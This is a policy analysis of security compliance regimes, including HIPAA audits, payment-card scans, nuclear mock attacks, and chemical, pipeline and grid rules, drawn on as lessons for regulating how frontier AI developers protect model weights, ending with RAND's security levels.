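In the first round, auditors found problems at all but 13 of 115 organisations. About two-thirds had no complete and accurate risk analysis. In a second round, in 2016 and 2017, auditors checked the risk analysis requirement at 63 healthcare organisations and judged that nine (14%) had substantially met it.

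These results are similar to those for defence contractors, even though one rule is mainly prescriptive and the other mainly risk-based. In both cases, organisations had worked for years under a duty that few people checked, and most failed when someone did. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the health audits had covered only 8 of the 180 HIPAA requirements and none of the physical or technical safeguards. An organisation with a good risk analysis could therefore pass without having those safeguards in place.

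### Checking the checkers

The payment-card industry requires many online shops to pass regular scans by an approved company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how well this works in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built a shopping website with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, so they knew what a good scanner should find. They then had six commercial scanners examine it.

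None of the six scanners tested fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanners certified the test site while it still had serious flaws. The researchers also ran a simple scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification.

Some flaws are hard for any scanner to detect from outside, but incentives may also matter. The shop chooses and pays the scanning company, and a company that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient competitor. An experiment with pollution audits suggests that this problem is real and that regulators can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions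 just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

That is stronger evidence than any of the cybersecurity cases provide, because the researchers chose the factories at random and measured pollution directly. Pollution is easier to measure than security, so the effect might be smaller for assessors of computer systems. But a regulator could copy most of the method by assigning and paying the assessors itself, and by planting known faults to see which assessors find them.

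### What applies to outcome standards too

Most of the rules in these cases are prescriptive or risk-based, so applying the findings to outcome standards takes some inference. Attestation seems to work worse for an outcome. "Every account uses a security key" describes the present, so a scan can largely confirm it and a prosecutor can prove it false. "A criminal gang could not steal our model weights" is a prediction that an executive could sign in good faith, and a later theft would not prove that the executive had lied. The False Claims Act would therefore give an outcome standard little support unless developers also had to attest to facts, such as the results of their latest attack test.

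Scans have a similar limit because they check for particular faults, and a system with none of those faults may still be open to attack. Live tests come closer to measuring an outcome, which is why the nuclear regulator stages mock attacks on power plants. Live tests are also useful for prescriptive rules, since they can show whether a required control stops an attacker.

Other problems arise under either kind of rule. A developer that hires its own testers can restrict what they attack, give them too little time or hire a less demanding team the next year, as an online shop can choose a lenient scanner. The inspector also needs to know which systems the rule covers, and the Defense Department often did not know this. Every check also becomes outdated. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and in that time a frontier developer might train several new models and move their weights to new data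 centres.

The shortage of assessors is less likely to recur for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and a few good teams could test each of them every year. It would be harder to find testers as skilled as the attackers the standard is meant to stop. Mitch and colleagues include government penetration tests in only one of their three possible compliance regimes for AI developers, a mandatory one that Congress would have to create. The other two rely on scans and outside audits, which would not show whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that wants to require that outcome will probably need the government's own hackers to test developers.

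## Outcome standards in nuclear, chemical, pipeline and electricity security

The US nuclear regulator defines an attacker that private companies running nuclear power plants must be able to stop, approves each plant's security plan, and tests the plan with a mock assault. Chemical sites and pipelines have also worked under outcome standards, though with much less testing, while electricity companies follow detailed rules. In all these industries, as with model weights, one company's security failure could harm many people outside the company.

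### The attacker a nuclear plant must stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that licenses nuclear plants, defines an attacker it calls the "design basis threat". The definition covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. The exact numbers are secret, but a public summary describes several well-trained people who carry their own weapons and have help from an insider.

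GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC arrived at its definition. The agency wrote the first version in the late 1970s and added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it raised the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and increased the size of the bomb. NRC staff study attacks around the world and ask who used a given weapon, how often, against what kind of target, and whether the attack took place in a stable country or a civil war. They chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells, and reasoned that several cells would not necessarily attack a single plant together. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that critics wanted the definition to include several coordinated attacks.

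The design basis threat is less severe than the worst possible attack. It leaves out attacks from the air, and a 1967 exemption means plants don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". Officials attribute that exemption to fears of a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. The NRC argues that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop every attack.

GAO accepted that the commissioners could take this into account, but found that they had no criteria for deciding what was reasonable. The commissioners left out two weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. The staff had already dropped other weapons after meeting with the industry, which considered some of them too expensive to defend against. NRC officials said the staff had changed their minds after further study of the intelligence. GAO did not show that this explanation was wrong, but it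 thought the process made the industry appear to have influenced the staff's decisions.

Under an outcome standard, a company that has to pass a test can lobby for the test to assume a weaker attacker. When the test's details are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the lobbying worked.

### Mock attacks and their results

An owner needs an NRC-approved security plan before it can operate a plant. The plan describes the site, the minimum number of guards and how they would respond to each kind of attack. After the 2003 revision, owners had a year to submit new plans and six more months to carry them out. According to the industry's trade association, owners had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

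The NRC then tests the defences in "force-on-force" inspections every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how these worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors walk round the site, check the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant.
2. With advice from serving members of US special operations forces, they design attacks aimed at possible weaknesses.
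3. A mock adversary force tries to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool of spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons.
4. One team of guards fights the mock attackers while another continues to protect the plant.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and judged the defence effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. It gave the marginal rating because the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set before the guards stopped them. In 2023 it judged the defence effective in 33 of 35 exercises, ineffective in one and indeterminate in one. From 2018 to 2025 it judged the defence ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

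These results could mean that plants defend themselves well or that the test is too easy. Plants know when an exercise is coming, and the attackers can't use more people or better weapons than the design basis threat allows. GAO observed three inspections and found that guards at one may have learned about the planned attack beforehand. It also judged one site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". Even so, GAO concluded that the exercises could reveal weaknesses that plants could then correct.

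Plants that failed have faced mild consequences. All eight ineffective exercises led to "green" findings, the least serious of four grades, which require no further action from the NRC once the plant has fixed the problem.

### Plants will soon run their own tests

The NRC is giving up much of its role in the exercises. Until the end of 2025, it ran two at each inspection. Since January 2026, it has run one and watched another that the plant runs. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a February staff paper, proposed going back to two in a single visit, because one exercise may end quickly or test only one route into the plant. The commissioners rejected this in April. Under their decision, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will stop running exercises after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 and will only observe one that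 the plant runs.

More exercises are more likely to reveal a weakness. A plant that would lose one mock attack in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single exercise and an 81% chance of passing two in a row.

The commissioners also agreed to let plants help write the attack scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and to treat exercises as a way to learn from mistakes. The staff had proposed that the NRC drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treat losing an exercise as a violation in itself. They argued that simulated weapons and time-outs can distort the result, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. These are reasonable complaints about any staged test, but without the labels the annual report to Congress would no longer count failed exercises, and the public would lose its main measure of whether plants can stop the attacker.

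The industry is developing a scoring method that would cap how many of the attackers' permitted capabilities a single exercise can combine, and the staff also plan to evaluate it. Companies would then influence both how hard the test is and how it is run.

In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the future exercises to a professional wrestling match. He argues they violate a law that requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest in these tests. The NRC's own staff warned that a larger role for plants could raise doubts about independence. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests the concern is justified, since auditors there reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance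 declines, but a decline will be harder to detect when the plants run the tests.

### Why nuclear cyber rules work differently

The NRC's cyber rule for nuclear plants, section 73.54 of its regulations, is also worded as an outcome standard. A plant must provide "high assurance" that its important systems are protected against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. In practice, each plant submits a cyber security plan and a schedule for carrying it out. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the official guide to complying with the rule, includes a long list of controls adapted from NIST's catalogue. Inspectors mostly check whether the plant has done what it committed to in its plan.

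Several differences between physical and digital attacks probably explain this. Guards can fight a mock battle without touching the reactor, but testers who attack a live control system might shut it down. A mock battle is also easier to judge, because the attackers either reach the equipment or they don't, whereas hackers who fail in a week might have succeeded in a month. The NRC can use past attacks to decide how large a terrorist team plants should prepare for, but hackers' abilities don't depend much on how many of them there are, and new tools can change those abilities quickly. In 2019 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* found that the inspection programme had no performance measures, and attributed this to technical and regulatory challenges.

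The NRC responded in 2021 with a new inspection procedure that lets plants use performance tests to show that their cyber defences work. Inspectors began using it in 2022, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that they have since found hundreds of deficiencies over two rounds of inspections. The 26 cyber inspections in 2025 produced 41 findings, while 259 checks of all other security areas at power plants produced 20.

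A long list of controls gives a plant many ways to fail, and nearly all of the findings in 2025 were of very low significance. The number of findings therefore doesn't show that plants are worse at stopping hackers than at stopping gunmen. The NRC expects that number to fall as plants gain experience. It is moving cyber inspections from every two years to every three, although its staff acknowledged that this could delay the discovery of faults that plants don't find themselves.

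A newer rule, the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, is closer to an outcome standard. It lists the consequences a cyberattack must not cause, and a plant builds a programme in proportion to them. The rule is an option for plants licensed under a separate part of the regulations.

### Eighteen standards for chemical sites

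The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied from 2007 until Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2023. They covered sites where terrorists might steal or release dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online survey. The department then put each site it judged high-risk in one of four tiers and gave it 120 days to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan.

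The programme covered about 3,300 sites in early 2020, including factories, farm suppliers and universities. A GAO podcast attributed the standards' flexibility to this variety, since a measure that suits a Texas oil refinery may not suit a corner store in rural Iowa. The department therefore set 18 performance standards, including one to "deter cyber sabotage", and let each site choose how to meet them.

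GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) describes the steps for approving a plan. Analysts read the plan, then inspectors visited the site to check whether the plan described it accurately and met the standards. If the plan fell short, they worked with the site to revise it. After approval, the site had to carry out the plan, and inspectors usually returned within 12 to 18 months to check that it had.

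Unlike the nuclear programme, CFATS did not define an attacker for its cyber standard. The requirement to "deter cyber sabotage" didn't specify whether a site had to stop an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service, so inspectors needed something else to judge plans against. For a site that relied little on computers, they looked for items such as password management, access control and staff training, which in effect turned the outcome standard into a short list of controls.

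Inspectors for the US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme never tested a site's security by trying to break into its network, partly because doing so might have disrupted the site's operations. An inspector could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but the site could refuse and offer documents instead. In 2018, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security measure how much the programme reduced sites' vulnerability. The recommendation was still open in April 2020.

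The programme's guide to the standards was also out of date. The department published it in May 2009 and expected to update it periodically, but by 2020 it had not revised the guide or set up a process for reviewing it. An industry association told GAO that some large companies had moved on to newer standards, while small ones probably still found the guide useful. The wording of an outcome standard may last for decades, but companies and inspectors also need examples of what meets it, and those can become outdated as quickly as a prescriptive rule.

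Expertise was also scarce. The programme had 136 inspectors, about one for every 24 sites, but only two cyber analysts. The two analysts reviewed the cyber section of every plan and also had to help inspect the roughly 130 sites (4%) that depended most heavily on computers.

### The switch in pipeline security

On 7 May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted files on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran dry. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

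The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines until May 2021, when it ordered the most important operators to report cyber incidents and appoint a security coordinator. In July it issued a second, prescriptive directive that required measures such as multi-factor authentication, password changes and patching.

Operators objected that many of the measures suited office computers but not the equipment that runs a pipeline. Restarting a pump's controller, for example, may interrupt the flow of fuel, and some controllers are too old to support modern logins. Operators also complained about short deadlines and a lack of consultation. They could propose alternative measures, but TSA had to assess each proposal and had few pipeline specialists.

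TSA replaced the directive in July 2022 with one that sets four outcomes. Operators must:

- separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if attackers get into the business network, and the reverse
- keep unauthorised people out of critical systems
- monitor those systems and detect attacks
- fix known flaws in good time, starting with the riskiest.

The first outcome addresses what went wrong at Colonial, which shut down its pipeline even though the attackers had hit only its business network. The July 2021 measures might have kept an intruder out, but that would not have helped a company that had already been breached and couldn't tell how far the damage extended.

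Each operator writes a plan for achieving the outcomes. Once TSA approves the plan, TSA inspectors can enforce it. Operators therefore still have to follow specific measures, but they write those measures themselves. Since 2023 they have also had to assess all the measures in their plans over three years and test parts of their incident response every year.

Prescription still had some advantages. Multi-factor authentication on one old account would probably have stopped the break-in at Colonial. TSA also issued its prescriptive directive within 11 weeks of the attack, while the outcome-based one took more than 14 months, and operators then needed time to write plans. A sensible regulator might require a few basic controls immediately and ask for plans to cover the rest.

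Checking compliance was a problem under either approach. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that TSA needed to track more closely whether operators had carried out the 2021 directives. Plans that differ from company to company take even more work to check. In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule that keeps the plan-based approach and extends it to railways, so the agency evidently preferred that approach. But there seem to be no public figures on whether operators suffered fewer cyber intrusions under it.

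### Detailed rules for the electricity grid

Electricity companies also began with voluntary standards, run by an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some companies didn't fully follow them, as Mitch and colleagues note, and NERC asked Congress for power to enforce them. Congress agreed in 2005. NERC now writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which a federal regulator approves and can enforce.

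The CIP standards are much more detailed than the pipeline outcomes. For important control systems, for example, a company must look for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk without it.

The early standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical, which left a large gap. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 31% of companies in a survey had identified at least one. Most of the detailed rules didn't apply to the other companies. Since 2016 companies have had to use fixed criteria, such as whether a power plant can generate at least 1,500 megawatts. A prescriptive rule can therefore fail in the same way as a risk-based one if companies decide how much of their equipment it covers.

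The CIP standards require multi-factor authentication for remote access to important control systems but not to ordinary business networks. The same rule for pipelines might not have covered the account that attackers used at Colonial Pipeline.

Companies have broken the CIP standards many times. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a group of companies it did not name. It rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. Some violations expose a company to danger. In a 2018 case, a contractor had copied details of about 30,000 of a utility's devices to a server where anyone on the internet could read them for 70 days. Others are closer to paperwork errors, such as checking for a patch after 36 days instead of the required 35, or losing the record of a check done on time.

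Too much attention to minor violations can take staff away from more useful security work. NERC has used a simpler process for low-risk violations since about 2012, so that companies can fix them without a full penalty case. Violation counts are a poor measure of security because companies report many violations themselves, and a careful company may find more than a careless one.

Detailed standards can also miss important safeguards. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review finding that the CIP standards did not fully address NIST's cybersecurity guidance. GAO also reported at the time that no cyberattack was known to have caused a power cut in the United States, but this might be due as much to attackers' restraint as to the standards.

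### What an outcome standard needs

The nuclear, chemical and pipeline programmes all relied on approved plans, but they differed in almost everything else:

| Programme | Defined attacker | Live test | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, physical | Yes, with secret details | NRC-run mock attacks, until 2028 | Trained inspectors with military advisers |
| Nuclear, cyber | Yes, but hard to apply | Optional, since 2022 | Inspectors with outside contractors |
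| Chemical, cyber | No | None | 136 inspectors and two cyber analysts |
| Pipelines, since 2022 | No | Operators assess themselves | Few specialists |

A defined attacker is the most important of these, because without one neither the company nor the inspector can tell how much security is enough. RAND's security levels for AI developers start from the same idea. But the nuclear definition exempts plants from defending against foreign governments, which are the most serious threat to model weights. Copying that exemption would defeat much of the purpose of an AI security rule. The regulator would instead have to decide how to divide defence against foreign intelligence services between the developer and the government, and publish its criteria.

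The regulator also has to approve the plan and check that the company follows it. Approval turns a broad outcome into specific promises that an inspector can enforce, and it lets the regulator reject an inadequate plan before anything goes wrong. Approval can't show that the plan would work against a real attacker, so the standard also needs to include testing.

Security at AI developers may be easier to test than security at reactors or chemical sites. Testers who broke into a system that stores model weights would not risk a meltdown, and the developer could put a harmless file beside the real weights for them to steal. The testers might still disrupt an expensive training run, so the developer and the regulator would have to agree on limits, which would make the test less realistic. The regulator should choose the testers and publish at least the number of failures, as the NRC did.

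Outcome standards depend on having enough skilled people to test whether they are met. The NRC's commissioners have asked staff to assess whether the agency could, by 2029, replace the contractors who support its cyber inspections, and to identify gaps in expertise before it does. A regulator of frontier AI would need only a few inspectors, but each would have to understand both AI systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services. If the government can't hire such people, a short list of required controls would probably protect model weights better than an ambitious outcome standard that nobody can test.

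## Enforcement, regulators' capacity and changes of policy

Finding a fault doesn't improve security until someone fixes it. If a federal agency fails to fix a fault, the White House can embarrass it and restrict its budget but can't fine it. A company can lose contracts, pay penalties or be ordered to stop work. In both cases, the regulator needs enough staff to enforce the rule, and the rule has to stay in force long enough for enforcement to work.

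### What can happen to an agency

OMB's strongest powers concern money. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets it recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency, hold back technology funds that Congress has already approved, or put someone else in charge of the agency's technology contracts. FISMA allows OMB to use these powers to enforce security rules.

These powers are awkward to use, because cutting an agency's technology budget will probably worsen its security. Agencies had to buy storage to comply with the logging rules, for example, and a budget cut would not have helped them do that. Other bodies have even less power. GAO and the inspectors general can only recommend changes. CISA can order an agency to disconnect equipment that the agency can't patch, but there is no fine for ignoring the order. The National Cyber Director, who advises the president, can review agencies' cyber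 budgets but can't align their spending, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), a review for the successor to a cyber commission that Congress created.

Publicity can work when the failure is bad enough. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, weeks after the breach became public, which gave other agency heads a good reason to take that summer's cybersecurity sprint seriously. Routine publicity seems to have much less effect. GAO publicly told 19 agencies to finish the logging work, and more than two years later none had shown that it had.

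### What can happen to a company

Mitch and colleagues found sanctions on companies that fall into three groups: penalties, the loss of something the company values, and public naming. FedRAMP can withdraw a cloud supplier's authorization, and the government can end a contractor's clearance for classified work. The NRC can suspend a nuclear plant's licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after operators slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The health department lists breaches that affect 500 or more people on a website often called the "wall of shame".

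Regulators use the harsher sanctions sparingly. They usually ask for a plan to correct the fault, which works only if someone checks that the company carried it out. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the office in charge of health privacy often didn't check. Its audits in 2016 and 2017 identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but it opened further reviews of only three and didn't require the organisations it audited to fix the problems.

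The office replied that the audits were voluntary and that fewer organisations would take part if an audit could lead to a penalty. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of correcting a fault, and said it had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The inspector general disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a penalty must still obey the rules. If a repair costs $3 million and the penalty is $1 million, then on the office's reading a hospital saves $2 million by paying the penalty and leaving the fault. On the inspector general's reading, the hospital must pay for both, but it may still leave the fault if it doesn't expect a follow-up check.

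Courts can also overturn penalties. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, over a stolen laptop and two lost USB drives that held unencrypted patient data. The rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the centre had one, although staff had not used it on those devices. A rule requiring encryption of patient records on every portable device would have been much easier to enforce.

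### How far agencies' results apply to companies

Agencies faced few consequences for missing the logging and zero-trust deadlines, so companies that faced fines might do better under the same rules. But defence contractors could already lose contracts and hospitals could already face penalties, and most of those that auditors examined still had gaps, probably because few of them expected an audit.

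Sanctions also affect what organizations tell a regulator. An agency could safely admit to GAO that it was years away from meeting the logging rules, but a company that risked a fine for the same admission would probably have its lawyers write a guarded answer.

Companies, unlike agencies, can also avoid some rules by giving up the work they cover. Mitch and colleagues point out that a firm can give up classified work if it finds the rules too burdensome. A frontier developer could likewise turn down government contracts, so a rule that covers only contractors might not apply to it. Fines may not deter it much either, since some AI laws allow fines of only a few million dollars, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

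Agencies' compliance rates are therefore a poor forecast of how AI companies would behave. The evidence on individual safeguards is more useful, because a security key stops the same attack at the Energy Department and at an AI company. Companies would probably also struggle, as agencies do, with rules that require changes to every system, although a rich company can hire people and buy equipment faster.

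### Fewer investigators, more complaints

The health-privacy office says it has too few people to do more. In its reply to the inspector general, it gave these figures, from which the last column follows:

| Fiscal year | Investigators | Complaints received | Complaints per investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 130 | 11,426 | 88 |
| 2022 | 60 | 51,779 | 863 |
| 2023 | 91 | 46,401 | 510 |

The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints roughly quadrupled. The office supplied these figures while asking for money, and the complaints include civil-rights cases as well as privacy ones. It also reported that large breach reports rose from 2 to 721, but the duty to report them was new in 2010, so the low starting figure probably means little. Even so, each investigator clearly had far more to do.

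The HHS Office for Civil Rights carried out no HIPAA audits between 2017 and the middle of 2024, and blamed a lack of money. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, which is over 10,000 for each investigator. A frontier AI regulator would oversee only a few companies, so it would not face that ratio. But Congress could still give it new duties without funding them, as it did when it required periodic HIPAA audits in 2009.

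### Cuts at CISA and NIST

CISA's staff fell by 29%, from 3,387 just before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to 2,389 by mid-December, according to figures from a congressional hearing reported by the news site CyberScoop. The acting director at the time told the hearing that the agency had "the required staff". But GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* quotes the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, saying that CISA was down to 2,200 and probably needed around 2,800, although its budget could support 3,400.

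Rebuilding has been slow. About 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them started and nobody left, CISA would still be about 350 short of Mullin's figure. In November the nominee for director gave senators only general answers about how he would restore the agency, according to Geller (2026) in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*.

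CISA's budget has been just as unsettled. MeriTalk reported that the administration proposed a cut of $495 million for fiscal 2026 and that a House subcommittee approved a cut of $134 million. For fiscal 2027, one White House document proposed a cut of $707 million and another suggested $361 million. The two documents may have used different starting points, according to CyberScoop (2026), because Congress had not yet passed the department's 2026 budget. In November 2026 CISA was running on temporary funding that would end on 11 December.

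It is hard to tell how much this has weakened enforcement. CISA still tightened its patching deadlines in 2026, but a small team can write a directive. Scanning networks, visiting sites and staging attacks take many more people, and a regulator that wanted to test AI developers' security would depend on that work.

NIST has also been given more work while its funding was in doubt. The White House's budget outline of May 2025 proposed cutting its budget by $325 million. A month later an executive order required it to write new guidance on patching and secure software. NIST met the patching deadline, so it still had enough staff for that work. Its unit for AI standards is small. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for what was then the AI Safety Institute, about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. The institute's first director left in February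 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It works with companies through voluntary agreements, so it cannot order a developer to fix anything.

### How the chemical-security law ran out

The chemical-security programme, CFATS, ended without a vote to abolish it when its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Congress had given the law an end date and extended it several times. That month the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Senate could pass the extension quickly only if no senator objected, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

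From that day CISA could not enforce the 18 standards or require inspections. CISA said it had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and that more than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap. At that rate, inspectors would have found gaps at more than 50 sites a month. Sites presumably kept most of the fences and alarms they had already paid for, but nobody could make a new site install any.

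An end date can be useful because it makes Congress ask whether a programme works. The department had been slow to measure how much CFATS reduced sites' vulnerability, so supporters lacked good evidence for renewal. But the House vote suggests that most members wanted to keep the programme.

Another security law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from some lawsuits when they share details of attacks. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Starks 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Starks describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, as the biggest obstacle to renewal.

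### An executive order rewritten after 141 days

President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. President Trump amended it on 6 June with Executive Order 14306. *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that Trump edited the order line by line instead of revoking it. The edits removed the work on digital identity documents and the duty on software suppliers to attest to their practices, and reduced the requirements for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. They also removed an instruction to try out more phishing-resistant logins, but left in place OMB's 2022 memo requiring such logins.

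The new order gives no reason for the removals. A White House fact sheet said that Biden's order had brought "problematic and distracting issues" into cybersecurity policy. The text in the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) shows that several parts survived, some in a new form:

- measures to secure the routing of internet traffic
- work on finding intruders in federal networks
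- NIST guidance on secure software, which suppliers may follow voluntarily
- a list of product types that widely support post-quantum encryption
- a move to a newer encryption protocol for internet connections by 2 January 2030
- security labels on internet-connected consumer products that the government buys, by 4 January 2027
- tracking of flaws in AI software, and wider access to data for research on cyber defence.

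The order was easy to undo because of when Biden issued it. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of its projects had not started. Trump kept Biden's 2021 order, which agencies had been carrying out for four years, but OMB later withdrew the logging and software memos that followed from it.

### Five ways to change a rule

The legal form of a rule affects both how quickly a regulator can update it and how easily a later government can remove it:

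| Form | Speed of revision | Ease of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Slow. Congress passed FISMA in 2002 and revised it in 2014. | Hard to repeal, but it can lapse if it has an end date |
| Regulation | Usually years. The HIPAA security rule dates from 2003, with changes in 2013 and a major update proposed in 2025. | Needs another public process and may end up in court |
| Executive order | As fast as the White House can draft one | A president can cancel it with a signature |
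| Agency memo or directive | Weeks or months | The agency can withdraw it at once |
| Reference to an outside standard | As fast as the standards body works, if the rule follows the latest edition | Lasts as long as the rule that cites it |

When a rule requires the current edition of an outside standard, its requirements can change before the regulator is ready. The Defense Department's contract clause required companies to follow whichever edition of NIST's Special Publication 800-171 was current when the department invited bids. When a new edition was about to appear in May 2024, the department told its contracting officers to keep using the old edition, because contractors had been preparing for that one. Federal regulations normally have to name a fixed edition, which prevents this problem, but the regulator must then amend the rule to adopt a new edition.

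Standards bodies can be slow too. NIST took seven years, from 2013 to 2020, to replace the fourth edition of its main catalogue of controls with the fifth. But it later added the patching guidance within three months of Trump's order, so small revisions can be quick when someone sets a deadline.

A rule can also lose most of its effect without being repealed. The CMMC regulation took years to write, but an instruction to contracting officers suspended most of it. Ma reports that the share of the commission's original 82 recommendations that the government had fully implemented fell from 48% to 35% in a year. The count comes from a group that campaigns for those recommendations. The group attributes the fall partly to staff and budget cuts, which can weaken a programme without any change to its rules.

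FISMA makes CISA's directives binding on civilian agencies, so the government has changed its patching deadlines three times since 2015 without a new law. A similar statute for AI developers could establish a duty to protect model weights, set the penalties, and let a regulator update the list of safeguards. A later administration could use the same power to cut the list to almost nothing, unless Congress wrote a few of the safeguards into the statute.

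## Model-weight security levels

A legal duty to protect model weights has to specify how much protection is enough. RAND's 2024 report on weight theft provides the most widely used scale, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5) defined by the attackers each should keep out. The report is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government security specialists.

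### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based mainly on the people, time and money behind them:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Lone professional hacker | SL2 |
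| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on an ordinary operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have less money and skill than a gang but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations are rare even for them.

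The report then lists 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. For each method, experts estimated the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. They put the chance of successful bribery at no more than 20% for OC1 and OC2, 60–80% for OC3 and OC4, and over 80% for OC5.

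RAND used these estimates to assign safeguards to levels. It generally placed a safeguard against an attack method in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with that method, so protection against bribery must be in place by SL3. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about what states can do.

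### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark listing the safeguards it considers the minimum for stopping that class of attacker. Each benchmark includes all the safeguards from the levels below. SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of good ordinary practice, though SL2 already requires hardware security keys for access to the weights.

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, and researchers use the model through software that returns results but never the weight files. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Staff with access go through screening every six months. An elite outside team tries to break in, using employee credentials and the system's source code. RAND gives no timetable for SL3. It notes that popular tools for debugging and studying models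 don't meet these conditions because they need full access to the weights.

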